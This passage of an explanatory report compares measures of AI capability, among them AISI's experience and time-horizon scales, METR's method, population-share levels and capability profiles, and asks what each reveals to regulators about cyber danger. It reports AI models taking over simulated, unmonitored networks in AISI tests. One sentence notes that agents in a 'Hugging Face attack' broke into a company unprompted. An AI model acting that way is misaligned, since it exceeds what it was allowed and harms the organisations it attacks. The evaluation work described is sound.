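| Apprentice | Someone early in a security career, or a less skilled hacker for hire | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | An experienced professional, or a specialist such as a ransomware developer | 3–10 years | 19 |
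| Expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of both attack and defence | At least 10 years | 8 |

The years are approximate. AISI's trends report puts apprentice tasks at under one year of experience in its summary and at one to three years in its glossary. The same report says expert tasks typically need more than ten years, while the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says "up to 10 years". Giving the expert tasks to people with three years' experience could test the rating. If many of them succeeded, the rating would be too high.

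Success rates have risen quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and in 2025 they completed about half. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

The 73% isn't directly comparable with the apprentice figures because AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at the harder tasks, but only 2.5 million on the easier ones. With so few tasks, very different results can also produce the same average. A model that averages about 73% on eight expert tasks might succeed about three times in four on each one, or it might always solve six and never solve the other two. In the first case, an attacker with three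 tries would succeed about 98% of the time on any task, while in the second, extra tries would make no difference.

AISI also points out that solving its expert tasks doesn't make a model an expert, because even these tasks test single skills, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

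By December 2026 this objection was much weaker. AISI had built Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two models had to plan the whole attack themselves, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools.

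The result still doesn't show that the models are experts by AISI's definition, which covers defence as well as attack, because Zero Energy tested only attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats. No security team was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models can reasonably be called expert at breaking into small networks that nobody is monitoring, which is already a serious ability.

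AISI's scale also doesn't show who can carry out a task once AI is available. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and people with technical backgrounds attempted hard security exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even with eight hours, both groups found the exercises very difficult. RAND reports that people without security expertise can now solve all of them using AI agents. An exercise that once needed years of experience would keep its rating on the scale, although far more people can now complete it.

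### Working time

METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates that time for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt each one several times. It then fits a curve relating the AI's success to task length.

In its simplest form, the curve is *p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*k*, where *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Two invented models with the same four-hour horizon show why *k* matters.

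| Human time for the task | Model with *k* = 2 | Model with *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.6% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 33% |

An employer would probably prefer the first model, which rarely fails on short jobs. The second is more worrying if an attacker can keep retrying a 16-hour task until it works. At an 80% success rate, the first model's time horizon is two hours and the second's is 15 minutes, so a published horizon means little without its success rate.

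METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It later estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the scale probably can't measure stronger models.

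A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and doesn't show how long the AI takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, but that is the model's running time, so it can't be compared with a 16-hour time horizon.

AISI applies METR's method to computer security. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The next two models AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI also calculated from METR's data, excluding Mythos Preview, that the 80% horizon on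 software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

AISI acknowledges that the time a task takes people predicts AI success only inexactly, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. It has also timed experts on only a little over a third of its security tasks. The other times are experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

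If all of AISI's time estimates were double the true times, each horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. Errors in the long tasks alone would distort the trend. Suppose a model's horizon really grows from one hour to six in a year, but the estimates for the long tasks are double the true times, so AISI records 12 hours. The true doubling time is 4.6 months, but the recorded one is 3.3. This is a concern because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

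AISI replies that human time is a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. It also found that the 4.7-month estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This shows that no one model produced the trend, but it doesn't test whether the task times are accurate, since every model took the same tasks. Still, AISI and METR both found that the horizons have doubled in months rather than years, and moderate errors in the task times would not change that.

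The larger problem is that the tasks are too short for the best models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, but the horizons then understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

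### Share of the population

Romero and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by how few people in the world could do it. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the task's level is *L* = −log_*B*(*p*), where the base *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a skill that 1 person in 100 has is at level 2, because 10² = 100. With a base of 5, it is at about level 2.9. Some of the paper's equations add half a level, which makes these levels 2.5 and 3.4 but leaves the distances between levels unchanged.

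Converting a level to a number of people helps in assessing danger. With a world population of about 8 billion and a base of 10, 800 million people are at level 1 or above and 800,000 are at level 4 or above. If an AI system let everyone at level 1 or above do something that used to require level 4, a thousand times as many people could do it. This comparison does not account for whether they could get the equipment or would want to cause harm.

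The scales build on ADeLe, a framework by Zhou and colleagues that lists 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. For each kind, a rubric describes questions at each level, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. An AI model rates each question on every demand, so a puzzle might score 4 for logical reasoning and 1 for attention. Prunty and colleagues, who wrote similar rubrics, set their levels partly by intuition about how many people could meet each one. Romero and colleagues try to replace that intuition with test results.

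Romero and colleagues used results from public tests, including PISA, which 15-year-olds take, TIMSS, which children of about 10 and 14 take, and a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR. None of these tests sampled the whole world, so they asked AI models to estimate the world population's success rate on each question, taking account of age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school. They gave the models the text of each question, a description of the people who took the test and those people's success rate on the question.

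The researchers tested this method on cases where they already knew the answer. They gave a model the success rate of one group, such as younger test-takers, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test.

| Test | Average error of the AI models' predictions | Average error if the group's own rate is used unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03–0.04 | 0.068 |
| TIMSS | 0.12–0.16 | 0.129 |

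An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. The AI models roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, the best of them was only slightly more accurate than the unchanged rate, and others were worse. The correlation between predicted and actual TIMSS rates was 0.59 in a cluster of mainly Western and English-speaking countries. It was 0.02, or almost no relationship, in another cluster that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural distance from the text the models learned from. This is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the whole world.

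The deeper problem is that the estimates for the world population come from language models. Prunty and colleagues answer a related objection, that a language model shouldn't rate questions used to test language models. They reply that the model only applies a rubric written by human experts, and that earlier research found good agreement between models and experts on this kind of work. This is a fair defence of the ratings, but it doesn't cover the extrapolation in Romero's study. In that study the model estimates how billions of people who never took a test would have done, and no human expert can check the answer.

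The errors also matter more for rare skills, because the scale is logarithmic. A skill that 1 person in 10,000 has is at level 4 with a base of 10. If the model's estimate of that share were three percentage points too high, the skill would appear to be at level 1.5. Actual errors on rare skills may be smaller, but school tests contain little evidence about such skills, and the skills that matter most for weapons are rare.

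Romero and colleagues also found that what a step up the ADeLe scale means differs greatly between abilities. They estimated a separate base for each ability, and the last column is calculated from those bases.

| Ability | Base | How many times rarer success becomes from level 2 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a competent person) | 31.95 | 1,021 |
| Attention | 17.19 | 295 |
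| Metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) | 6.70 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 26 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1.6 |

With these bases, about 1 person in 295 is at level 2 or above in attention, and about 1 in 87,000 is at level 4 or above. In spatial reasoning the shares are 63% and 40%, so level 4 is much rarer in attention than in spatial reasoning. Comparing levels across abilities therefore requires converting them with these bases first. The bases for some abilities are uncertain because few questions make high demands on those abilities.

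Accurate population shares for each ability, measured on separate scales, are not enough to work out what share of people have all the abilities a task needs. If a task needs two abilities, each found in 1 person in 100, the share with both could be as high as 1 in 100 if the same people have both, or 1 in 10,000 if the abilities are unrelated.

### Profiles of several abilities

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would score a system separately on ten mental faculties. Each score is the percentage of adults in the human sample that the system outperforms on private tasks when both have the same instructions and tools. Eight faculties are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

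The profile's main advantage over a single level is that it shows a system's weaknesses. But Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only for invented systems. They acknowledge that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

The percentage of people a system outperforms can't go above 100. If 1 adult in 10,000 has the skill of a specialist, a sample of 1,000 adults has a 90% chance of containing no specialists. A system could then outperform everyone in the sample while being worse than the specialists, and could later overtake them without any change in its score. A larger sample would help, but one big enough to include many specialists in every dangerous field would be very expensive.

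Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system directly on the work it will do, and separately measuring its speed and its propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). They don't offer the profile as a test of safety. Propensities greatly affect how dangerous a system is. In the Hugging Face attack, part of the problem was that the agents could break into a company, and part was that they did so when nobody had asked them to.

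The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar set of AI capability indicators in 2025. It rates AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving and robotics, each with five levels that run up to full human ability. Officials can read a five-level scale easily, but each level covers such a wide range that a system could become much more dangerous without reaching the next one.

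### What a change in the measure would tell a regulator

A regulator can use one of these measures to detect a change in danger only if the measure covers the ability that changed and has not already reached its maximum.

| Measure | Does a rise suggest more danger? | When it could miss a growing danger |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | Yes for computer security, because AISI's tasks are parts of real attacks | The model already solves most expert tasks |
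| Working time | Yes for AISI's security tasks, less clearly for METR's software tasks | The model already completes the longest tasks |
| Share of the population | Only if the harmful task depends on the ability that rose | The ability is too rare for the tests to measure |
| Profile of faculties | Only if weakness in that faculty was holding back a harmful use | The system already outperforms the whole sample |

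AISI's two measures are the most useful of these for regulators, because their tasks resemble the harm. A higher reasoning score might mean that a model is more dangerous, more helpful to doctors or both. A model that newly succeeds at finding and exploiting security flaws has a dangerous ability, even if that ability is also useful. The two measures cover only computer security, so a regulator concerned with biological viruses would need a comparable set of laboratory tasks.

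But AISI's two measures had little room left to rise by late 2026. Mythos Preview had already completed the longest security tasks in the spring, so the time horizon could hardly have shown how much stronger the Astra models were. Zero Energy did show the improvement, without a human yardstick. AISI reported that the models took control of a protected but unmonitored network, at a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks after the result, although its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

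A human comparison would still be useful alongside such a result, because a regulator would want to know how many people could have broken into Zero Energy without AI. The answer would show how much the models increase the number of possible attackers. Romero's scale is designed for such questions, but nobody can answer this one from school tests.

Danger can also grow when open-weight models improve, even if the best models don't. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator who tracked only the best score on any measure would miss this progress. AISI found it by running the same tasks on both kinds of model, which is a good use of the experience scale even if its years are only rough estimates.

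Price also matters, and neither years of experience nor the time horizon includes it. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

A rise on AISI's scales can also overstate the danger. RAND notes that tests of AI's attack skills leave out how much AI helps defenders. If attackers and defenders both became twice as effective, the scales would rise but the number of successful break-ins might not. A regulator would also have to test how well AI finds and repairs flaws, and check how many organisations use it for that.

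Keeping tests like Zero Energy ahead of the models takes a lot of work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt and on all 11 that followed.
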